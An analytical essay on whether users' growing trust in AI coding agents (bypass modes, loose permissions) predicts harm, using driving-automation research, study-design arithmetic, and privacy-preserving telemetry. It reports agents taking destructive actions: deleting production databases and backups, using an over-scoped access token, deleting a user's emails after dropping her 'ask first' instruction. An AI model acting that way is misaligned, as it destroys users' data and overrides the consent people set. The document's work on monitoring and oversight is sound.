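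IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do that. Users respond in the same way when they approve a permission prompt without reading it. An employer who judges teams by the number of security alerts could see that number fall simply because developers have learned what sets off an alert.

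One driver accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts, so the fall in the most serious warnings depends heavily on one person. The researchers also didn't code whole trips, so they can't show that drivers became less attentive between reminders. The escalating warnings did help somewhat, because long lapses became rarer. It remains unclear whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones.

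### Larger and newer studies

Other researchers have found little or no drift. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) followed ten Dutch drivers through a month of manual driving and then two months with automation. How far the drivers turned their heads did not change with experience. But this is a weak measure, because drivers can look down at a phone without turning their head. Stapel and colleagues had also tried to infer where drivers were looking from their head position, but judged the resulting 69% accuracy insufficient.

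An earlier four-week study, summarised in the same paper, followed 120 drivers, far more than the Volvo and Tesla studies combined. Those drivers did secondary tasks about 60% of the time whether the automation was on or off, and spent the same share of time looking away from the road. Their response times to requests to hold the wheel also stayed the same over the four weeks. This is good evidence that partial automation doesn't distract every group of drivers. The steady response times are less reassuring, because Tesla drivers' response times also stayed the same while they spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

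In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers were ready for the automation to fail. Forty-five people each made five simulator drives, a day or two apart. The automation worked perfectly for one group, while for the other it sometimes warned the driver that it had reached its limits and handed back control. On the last drive, the automation failed to respond to a speed-limit sign and a construction barrier, without warning.

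| On the last drive | Perfect system | System that sometimes handed back control |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Reacted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share barely changed over the five drives. Individual glances tended to lengthen, especially in the group with the perfect system, but the researchers didn't test that trend statistically. The average share of time spent looking away didn't indicate that one group would react more slowly to the failure. Staging the failure revealed this difference directly, as a seeded test can with an agent.

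The 20% may have stayed steady because of the monitoring. The simulator warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty, which discouraged the behaviour the researchers were trying to measure. An employer who blocks bypass mode creates the same problem for measuring user-granted autonomy. The comparison between groups is also less certain than a randomised one, because Nkusi and colleagues recruited the groups months apart. Most participants were young men.

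The largest dataset has limited bearing on drift, because the analysis covers separate events rather than changes in each driver's habits. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking back control on real roads. They kept only 6,206, because drivers also take over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. A count of how often users interrupt an agent likewise includes routine interruptions.

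Wang and Zhou also show that drivers aren't immediately safe after taking over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the five before. Someone who stops an agent may likewise need time to find out what it has done.

System design also influences drivers' habits. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of owners of partially automated cars. Owners whose automation switches off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than owners whose systems allow some manual steering. An agent that lets users correct it without ending its run might similarly encourage them to stay involved, though the survey doesn't test this.

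### Whether inattention predicted crashes

To serve as a leading indicator, these measures would have to identify drivers who later crash more. The month-long studies are far too small to show whether they do. The Volvo follow-up covered about 8,600 miles, and the Tesla drivers covered about 12,200 with Autopilot on. American police record roughly two crashes per million miles, so at that rate researchers would expect about 0.04 crashes in the two studies combined.

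The indirect evidence for a link is good. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that tasks that occupy the eyes and hands raise crash risk in ordinary driving. In IIHS's 2020 account, Reagan said that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every investigation the institute had seen of a fatal crash with partial automation.

But crash investigations only cover drivers who crashed. Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, so an investigator would find distraction before many crashes among such drivers even if it didn't contribute to them. To estimate the added risk, researchers have to compare how often drivers are distracted just before crashes with how often they are distracted during ordinary driving. Police records don't help much because officers usually leave phone use out of crash reports, as IIHS reported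 in August 2026.

Crash statistics are also inconclusive. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police data from 17 states to compare Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. If the automation made drivers dangerously inattentive, cars with it might be expected to crash more. Cicchino found no sign of this, but also no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes.

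The Nissan results show how easily such a comparison can mislead. On highways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. But on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers seldom use the system, the same cars had 43% fewer. Something other than the automation probably made these cars safer, such as better headlights or more careful owners.

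An analyst can use the same check on agents. If teams with loose permissions also have more accidents in systems their agents can't reach, the permissions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cicchino could also have missed a real increase in risk, because the data showed which cars had the system but not whether drivers were using it. If drivers used it for 10% of their highway miles and it doubled their risk during those miles, their total highway risk would rise by only 10%. The results for BMW cars were compatible with anything from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more, so a 10% increase could easily go unnoticed.

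The evidence therefore supports treating inattention as a hazard. But researchers have not established that a given rise in hands-off driving predicts a given rise in crashes, even though they have in-car cameras and decades of crash records.

### What regulators counted and required

American regulators acted mainly in response to crashes rather than studies of attention. In May 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla hit a truck while Autopilot was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after Teslas struck parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after the Florida crash. That delay falls within Rasmussen's estimate of six to ten years for how long regulators take to develop adequate rules.

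NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had already received it. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Anyone who responds to autonomy drift by changing an agent's settings should check how many users change them back.

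In June 2021, NHTSA had also ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on during the 30 seconds before impact. The order gave the agency information that police reports often lack, but the counts aren't enough to rank manufacturers by safety because they don't include the miles drivers covered with each system. Companies whose cars report crashes automatically also learn of more crashes than companies that rely on customers to report them, so better telemetry can make a company look more dangerous.

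In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order so that companies no longer had to report a crash involving partial automation if the only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports after that date could therefore come from the new rule rather than from safer driving. In August 2025, the agency opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Delays that long make crash counts much less useful as a warning.

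California has collected a measure that seems closer to an agent's interruption rate. Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver have had to report each "disengagement", meaning any time the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. But the companies judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and some test on much harder roads than others. A company can also improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which could make testing more dangerous.

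Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the takeover rate depends on which takeovers are counted. The company recorded one about every 1.1 miles when it counted nearly all of them, and one about every 2,000 miles after it began counting only "important" ones in the middle of the year. In April 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed rules for collecting data on more specific events, such as hard braking and vehicles that become stuck.

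Regulators use attention measures most directly in driver-monitoring requirements. Nkusi and colleagues describe a change in the United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply. Systems approved under the older Regulation 79 typically checked for hands on the wheel, while Regulation 171 requires newly approved systems to track the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback. The five-second limit in the simulator came from Regulation 171, and the limit of ten seconds in thirty came from Euro NCAP, which rates cars for European buyers. Eight of the 22 drivers with the perfect system still crashed or came within 1.5 seconds of crashing.

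In the United States, IIHS used its research to create ratings that pressured manufacturers without having the force of law. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a car should alert an inattentive driver in two ways, such as by sound and light, within 10 seconds. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down.

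Meeting these limits doesn't guarantee safety. General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for reminders, but IIHS gave the system only a "marginal" rating overall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Ford's systems also met the reminder requirements, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. These crashes show that a driver can fail to prevent a crash in a car with timely reminders, though two crashes can't show how dangerous a system is.

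### Which driving measures apply to agents

The table matches each driving measure to the closest measure for agents.

| Driving measure | Closest agent measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | Share of actions that run without the user's approval | A driver can put a hand back at any moment, while a permission lasts until someone changes it |
| Glances away from the road | None in ordinary telemetry | A log doesn't show whether anyone is watching |
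| Secondary tasks | Number of agents running at once | Running several agents may be part of the job |
| Attention reminders | Permission prompts | A reminder responds to the driver's behaviour, a prompt to the agent's next action |
| Escalated warnings and lockouts | Blocks by automated review that return the user to manual approval | The agent's actions set off the blocks, even if the user is attentive |
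| Response time | Decision time at a permission prompt | A fast response is good in a car but may mean that the user hasn't read the prompt |
| Takeovers | Interruptions | Both include many routine interventions |
| Response to a staged failure | Catch rate in a seeded test | The driver has to notice the problem without a prompt |
| Crashes per mile | Harmful actions per unit of agent work | Agents have no standard unit of work |

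The largest difference between driving and supervising an agent is timing. Drivers in the simulator had just under six seconds between the speed sign and the barrier. A developer may have days to review an agent's code before releasing it, so looking away while the agent works is often harmless. Deleting files or sending an email leaves no time for review, so supervising these actions is much more like driving. An indicator should therefore separate actions that someone can review before they take effect from actions that take effect immediately.

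Harm caused by an agent can also stay hidden much longer than harm from a crash. A crash has a time and place, and investigators can ask what the driver was doing just before it. If an agent copies a password into a public file, an attacker may not use it for months. To connect that harm to a loss of oversight, an investigator would need old records of the permissions the user granted and the actions the agent took, and the company may have deleted them by then.

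Cars can now transmit data on where a driver is looking. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses driving and eye-tracking data sent wirelessly by more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles during a year of everyday and test driving. Researchers have tracked the gaze of people using coding agents, but only in small studies. Even if every developer had a camera, gaze data would be less informative than it is in cars, because a developer looking at the right window may still not understand the command in it.

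Agent activity also has no standard unit like the mile. Suppose an agent causes one harmful error in every 1,000 actions, and an update makes it split each command into two smaller ones. The rate falls to one in 2,000, although the agent does the same work and causes the same harm. Counting hours has a similar problem because a faster agent can do more damage per hour. Completed tasks are a better unit, but analysts would have to group them by type and possible damage, because a task can be anything from renaming a file to rebuilding a payment system.

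## Testing whether drift comes before harm

None of the research described so far tracked users' permissions over time and then counted the harm their agents later caused. The published evidence is one comparison between permission modes and several collections of incidents, neither of which can show whether autonomy drift predicts harm.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose an employer wants to know whether developers whose exposure scores rose in March have more harmful sessions in May. It should define harm before looking at the data, because an analyst who can adjust the definition afterwards will usually find one that supports the expected result. A workable definition is an action that the user didn't ask for, rated 7 or higher on Anthropic's severity scale and discovered within 90 days. Raters shouldn't know the permission mode, since they may judge a deletion more harshly if nobody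 approved it.

The 90 days allow for harm that surfaces late. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that, in public reports that made clear whether and when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately. Another 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, usually because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

The employer must also use permissions recorded before the accident, because people tighten their settings afterward. A snapshot taken a week later could make the most careless users look like the most careful. To calculate an accident rate, the employer needs a count of all sessions, including those without accidents.

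Finally, the test needs a gap between the warning and the harm. If the employer takes a month to respond to a warning, the test should check whether March's scores predict harm in May, leaving out April. The change in a score should also improve on the predictions the employer could make without it. A developer who has had a score of 29 for a year may be more dangerous than one whose score has just risen from 0 to 6. The analyst can first predict harm from the number of sessions, the type of work and the current score. The analyst can then check whether adding the recent change improves predictions for users left out of the original analysis.

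### Three study designs

The most direct design is a cohort study. The analyst records every user's permissions each month, then compares later harm among users who loosened control with harm among similar users who didn't. This ensures that the harm counted came after the loosening, and it gives a rate of harm for each group.

The main weakness of this test is that users choose when to loosen control. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. If developers keep tight control over their most dangerous work, loose permissions will look safer than they are. If they loosen control under deadline pressure and also write hastier instructions, loose permissions may appear to cause harm that came from the haste. Comparing each user's loose months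 with their own tight months removes lasting differences between users, such as skill, but not the effect of a deadline.

A second design starts with the harmful sessions. The analyst matches each one to perhaps four ordinary sessions from the same week, with the same software version, type of task and level of user experience, and compares the permissions each user's agent had a month earlier. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases, because it requires detailed records for only a few hundred cases. The analyst shouldn't match sessions on length. Agents without approval prompts may run longer, which gives them more chances to do damage, so matching on length would hide part of the effect.

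The third design uses changes that users didn't choose. One example is the staggered switch to automated review, which Anthropic also announced for most other Claude apps in October. An analyst could compare the change in harm on plans that switched early with the change on plans that hadn't switched yet. The comparison should include everyone on each plan, because people who kept their old setting probably differ from those who accepted the new one.

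This design best accounts for users' own choices, but it tests the effect of automated review, and an employer may be more worried about bypass mode. Employers could run a better experiment by withdrawing bypass mode from teams in random order. Teams that still had it would serve as the comparison, and nobody would have to loosen control for the study.

### How many sessions a test takes

Serious harm is rare, so any of these studies has to be large. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

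sessions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful sessions in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If loosening control doubles the rate of harmful sessions from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the study needs about 235,000 sessions per group. The analyst would expect only about 24 harmful sessions in one group and 47 in the other.

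An employer with 200 developers who each start five sessions a day would collect about 240,000 sessions in a working year. Even if half the sessions had loose permissions, the employer would need nearly two years to fill both groups, and the models would change several times during that period.

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one user's sessions resemble each other. If each user contributes 1,000 sessions and the correlation between any two of a user's sessions is 0.001, the required number of sessions doubles.

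Testing a change of default can take even more sessions, because not everyone follows it. Suppose switching halves the rate of harm from 2 to 1 in 10,000 sessions, but only half of sessions switch. The overall rate falls to 1.5 in 10,000, and detecting that drop takes more than a million sessions per group.

Matching considerably reduces the number of sessions a study has to examine. If a quarter of ordinary sessions run in bypass mode, about 100 harmful sessions and 400 ordinary ones would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds of harm. But at the rates above, it would take about 800,000 sessions to produce 100 harmful ones, so only a product's maker, or many employers together, could run the study soon.

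### The comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has published the only direct comparison of harm under different permission modes. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under automated review. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

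These percentages aren't harm rates for all sessions, because the denominator contains only flagged ones. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 60 | 60 |
| Sessions flagged | 952 | 2,500 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Serious harm among all sessions | 0.06% | 0.06% |

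The two modes are equally harmful here, and the whole difference arises because the safety systems flag more harmless sessions under automated review. That could happen if those sessions run longer and contain more actions that look suspicious. The bias could also go the other way, and Anthropic's figures would then understate the advantage of automated review. Publishing the number of flagged and total sessions in each mode would help settle this, and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions would show how much harm the safety systems miss.

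Users also chose their mode, since automated review was optional at the time. Developers working on live databases, where mistakes are more likely to reach a severity of 7, may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Accounts that share their data may differ from those that don't, for example if companies with sensitive code refuse more often. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so nobody else can calculate the margin of error.

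The result is still evidence against the assumption that removing human approval always increases harm, since the sessions with manual approval looked much worse. This fits the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. But the comparison leaves out bypass mode, and because it doesn't follow anyone over time, it can't show whether a user who loosens control this month is more likely to suffer harm next month.

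### Why incident counts need a denominator

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub. The researchers found failures of the product's safeguards in 218 reports, mistakes by the model in 168, and inadequate user review in 105, including 80 with prompts turned off. One report could have several causes.

Whether 80 out of 290 reports suggests that running without prompts is risky depends on how common that practice is. The odds that a report involved no prompts are 80 to 210, or 0.38. Suppose a quarter of all comparable sessions ran without prompts, which is the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June 2026. The odds among comparable sessions would then be 0.33, giving an odds ratio of 0.38 to 0.33, or about 1.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and with only 290 reports, chance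 alone could easily produce 1.14.

| Assumed share of ordinary sessions without prompts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.43 |
| 25% | 1.14 |
| 40% | 0.57 |

The same 80 reports can therefore make running without prompts look dangerous, neutral or protective. The 25% is only illustrative, because it comes from one product at a later date, while the reports cover 13 products. Counting actions instead of sessions would also change the result. If sessions without prompts averaged twice as many actions as the others, they would account for 40% of all actions, and the ratio per action would be 0.57.

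The numerator is uncertain too. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. If all 80 reports without prompts were among the 158, the odds ratio would rise to about 3.1.

Larger collections have the same problem. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases and placed 242 (35%) at high autonomy. They warn that these numbers reflect what people reported, and they draw no conclusions about how often failures occur. They also found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements consistently, so even a perfect count of ordinary sessions would leave the permission settings in most incidents unknown.

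Companies that make agents could supply the missing denominators. In July 2026, Codex's engineering lead, Thibault Sottiaux, responded to reports that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions happened "most commonly" with full access on and without a sandbox or automated review. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed "most commonly" to "almost always". Neither gives the share of sessions that ran with full access, which OpenAI could calculate from its own records.

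There is good reason to believe Sottiaux's explanation, because a sandbox can block the kind of deletion involved. The model sometimes redefined the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, then deleted that folder by mistake. But the reports appeared shortly after a new model launched, so users who had granted full access months earlier could have lost their files without loosening any permissions that summer. The share of sessions with full access would have indicated how many people were vulnerable, but not that harm was about to rise.

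### What telemetry would have shown in real incidents

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file, which records what it has built. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev added the new site to the setup that ran his courses to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.

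He had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began building everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he was running the agent in bypass mode, so it was already creating resources while he was still wondering why it needed a hundred. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Then he copied the old files across, and the agent unpacked them, replacing the new state file with the one describing the live site.

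The agent next proposed deleting everything in the state file with one command. Grigorev thought the proposal made sense and let the agent run the command. It deleted the course database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

The table shows what the signals described earlier would probably have recorded.

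| Signal | What the records would have shown |
|---|---|
| Permission mode | Bypass mode, in Anthropic's records. An employer's log shows only later changes of mode |
| Approval rate and decision time | Nothing, because bypass mode shows almost no prompts |
| Interruptions | At least one, which looks like attentive supervision |
| Connected services | Little or nothing, if the agent used cloud credentials already on the laptop |
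| Commands | The deletion command, with detailed logging on, but not that it now applied to the live site |

Telemetry would therefore have shown that Grigorev was exposed, but not that he had drifted, since neither account says how long he had used bypass mode. Manual approval might not have saved the database, because he had seen the final command and agreed with it. But it would have given him two earlier chances to intervene, before Terraform started building and before the agent unpacked the old files.

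Grigorev immediately stopped letting agents run Terraform commands or write files, and he now reviews every plan himself. A researcher who looked up his permissions the following week would have found them exceptionally cautious.

The case of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, is closer to drift in the usual sense. She had tried an email workflow with the agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). The agent then started deleting her email without asking. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she "got overconfident" because the test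 had gone well.

A log of connected accounts could have recorded the agent's move from the test inbox to the real one, but only if it distinguished the two. A simple count of connected services might have stayed at one throughout. The warning might also have come too late. Published reports don't say how long the agent had access to the real inbox before it began deleting emails.

Yue had told the agent to ask before acting, but only in their conversation, so an analyst looking at her settings would not have seen the instruction or its loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction when it condensed its conversation history. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) argues that if the software had stored her consent as a structured record, and the agent had deleted the emails through a structured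 tool, an auditor could have identified each unapproved deletion. Such an audit would show what went wrong only after the deletions, so it wouldn't predict them.

In other cases, the danger comes from a credential. In April 2026, a Cursor agent working on a routine task for the company PocketOS found an access token issued for managing web domains. The token could also delete live data, and the agent used it to erase the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. A chart of permission modes would not have shown that the token could delete data.

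The clearest example of loosening before harm, though also the least documented, comes from one of the 290 reports. A Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Telemetry could have recorded when the user turned the protection off, and a reminder to turn it back on might have prevented the loss. But this case can't show how many other users turned off the same protection and lost nothing.

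### Near misses as a more frequent outcome

A near miss is a dangerous action that did little or no lasting damage because something stopped it or someone could undo it. If near misses are a hundred times as common as serious harm, a doubling would raise them from 1% to 2% of sessions. A study could detect that with about 2,300 sessions per group instead of the 235,000 needed for serious harm, and the employer with 200 developers could collect enough in about a week.

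Automated review already produces many candidate cases for this test. Anthropic describes one at its own offices in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work".

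That figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. An earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the current version had the same error rate and checked 25 actions in a typical session, false alarms alone would cause at least one block in nearly 10% of sessions. People therefore need to examine a random sample of blocks before counting them as near misses.

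The number of blocks also rises when the reviewer improves. Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a month. A reviewer that catches 83 leaves 17 to cause harm, and a better one that catches 93 leaves 7. Near misses rise by 12% while harm falls by more than half. The count also depends on the mode, so if a careful user moved to bypass mode, her recorded near misses would fall to zero.

A product's maker could avoid both problems by running one fixed version of the reviewer over the logged actions from every mode, without blocking any, and counting the dangerous ones. The count should separate actions that someone stopped from actions that ran. The stopped actions mostly show how often agents attempt something dangerous, while the others show how often nobody stops the attempt, which is what looser permissions are supposed to affect. In Grigorev's session, a dangerous action ran within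 about an hour of the loss, when Terraform began creating a hundred resources before he had finished reading the plan.

The analyst would still have to check whether near misses lead to harm. Deleting a scratch folder and deleting a customer database may have different causes, so fewer deleted folders may not mean fewer deleted databases. Public incident collections can't help much, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues excluded cases that involved no actual failure or harm. The best check would be to compare teams with the same level of use and see whether those with more near misses in one quarter suffer serious harm more often in the next. Most employers would see too few serious incidents to do this on their own, so they would have to combine their records or rely on the company that makes the agent.

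## What privacy allows to be measured

Pooling records from many employers, or leaving the study of harm to the company that makes the agent, puts information about thousands of people's work in one place. Its sensitivity depends on what the analyst collects. Settings data include the permission mode, the number of allow-rules, and whether the user approved or refused each prompt. Content data show what the agent did and why, including the user's instructions, the commands and the files.

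### Which parts of the index need content

| Measure | Are settings data enough? | What content would add |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode and sandbox | Yes | Nothing |
| Breadth of allow-rules | Yes, if the product sorts rules by type | The exact commands and folders |
| Powers of connected accounts | Yes, from each service's access settings | Which powers the agent used |
| Prompt share, approval rate and decision time | Yes | Whether the user should have approved |
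| Catch rate in seeded tests | Yes, because the product supplies the dangerous prompt | Nothing |
| Type of work | Only roughly | The purpose of the session |
| Reasons for interruptions | No | The user's correction |
| Severity of harm, and whether the user asked for the action | No | Both, although some damage appears only later |

An analyst can therefore calculate the exposure score from settings alone, but needs content to test whether a rising score leads to harm.

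The text of an allow-rule can name a client's server or an unannounced product. To keep such details private, the agent can sort the rules on the user's computer and send only a category, such as "any Python script". Similarly, OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex has a separate switch for recording prompt text, so an employer can log approval decisions without logging what people typed.

### How Clio summarises conversations

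Anthropic built Clio to study content without having staff read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose the fictional developer stops her agent because it is editing the wrong database. Clio would process her session as follows:

1. A model reads the session and answers a set question, such as "Why did the user interrupt?" Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so it might answer "to correct the choice of database".
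2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.
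6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories and shows staff the descriptions and totals.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio identified the correct broad topic 94% of the time. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. Judging whether someone was supervising an agent is much harder than recognising a topic, so the 94% result doesn't show that a model can do it.

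### Rare harms and unreadable records

Minimum group sizes can remove the sessions that matter most. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use this tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. If one session in 10,000 involved serious harm, a sample of that size would contain about 25. A minimum of 50 conversations per group would remove them all, even if they formed a single group. Deleted databases and leaked passwords would probably fall into separate, smaller groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company plans to raise its minimums substantially.

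Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify an isolated case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and can link results to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff see these results. Outsiders lack this access, which is needed to study rare harm, so they have to rely on the company's totals.

Mistakes are also hard to find when nobody can read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual use. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had misled the model.

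The wording of a question matters especially in a study of oversight. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. If asked "What did the user fail to check?", the model would therefore report a failure every time unless it could answer "nothing notable". Automatic records can be used to check some of the model's labels. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, more than 90% of the sessions that its model labelled as creating or modifying code did show changed lines. No automatic record can confirm that a user understood a command, so an analyst would also need volunteers who agree to let people read some of their sessions.

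A further difficulty is that a drift index has to link each user's records from month to month. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that the tool never analyses a specific individual's or customer's behaviour. The company's privacy assessment for outside research also assumes that each study draws a fresh sample, and Anthropic says it would revisit the assessment before supporting research over time. Software could link the records without showing anyone an individual's history, but Anthropic would first have to extend its privacy assessment to cover this.

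### How much these systems can leak

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using public conversations mixed with 100 invented medical ones. When they knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the illness in 39% of cases with Claude models, versus 22% when they guessed from those facts alone. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which they had confidently extracted an illness. In a smaller test, they recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 coding requests, but these requests stressed that the key must stay exactly as written.

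The attack worked less often on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it recovered the illness in only 2% of cases with Claude models, but it was right every time it gave an answer.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system because the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing a study's question or dates. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks on the published results and couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations. The attack may well be very difficult at Anthropic's scale, but the audit doesn't establish a limit on what the descriptions can reveal.

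Publishing counts instead of written descriptions avoids much of this risk, but counts can still reveal what one person did. Suppose a team of 50 reports that 12 people use bypass mode. One person leaves, and the next month the remaining 49 report 11. If nobody else changed modes, everyone on the team now knows that their former colleague used bypass mode.

### Adding noise with differential privacy

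Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that no one person's data visibly changes the result. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

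To publish the share of users in bypass mode, the analyst counts them and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution. One person can change the count by at most one, so at ε = 1 the noise needs a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 users, and no δ is necessary.

Repeated releases need more noise, because someone could average them to cancel it out. The epsilons of the separate releases add up, so the analyst has to divide the total between them:

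noise in the share = √2 × number of releases ÷ (total ε × number of users)

The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each release, in percentage points, for a total epsilon of 1.

| Users | One release | Four quarterly releases | 52 weekly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 11 | 147 |

The share of Claude Code users with a shell allow-rule was rising by about one percentage point a week in June 2026. Weekly releases would show that rise almost immediately among 100,000 users, but with only 50 users, even a year's rise of 52 points would be indistinguishable from the noise.

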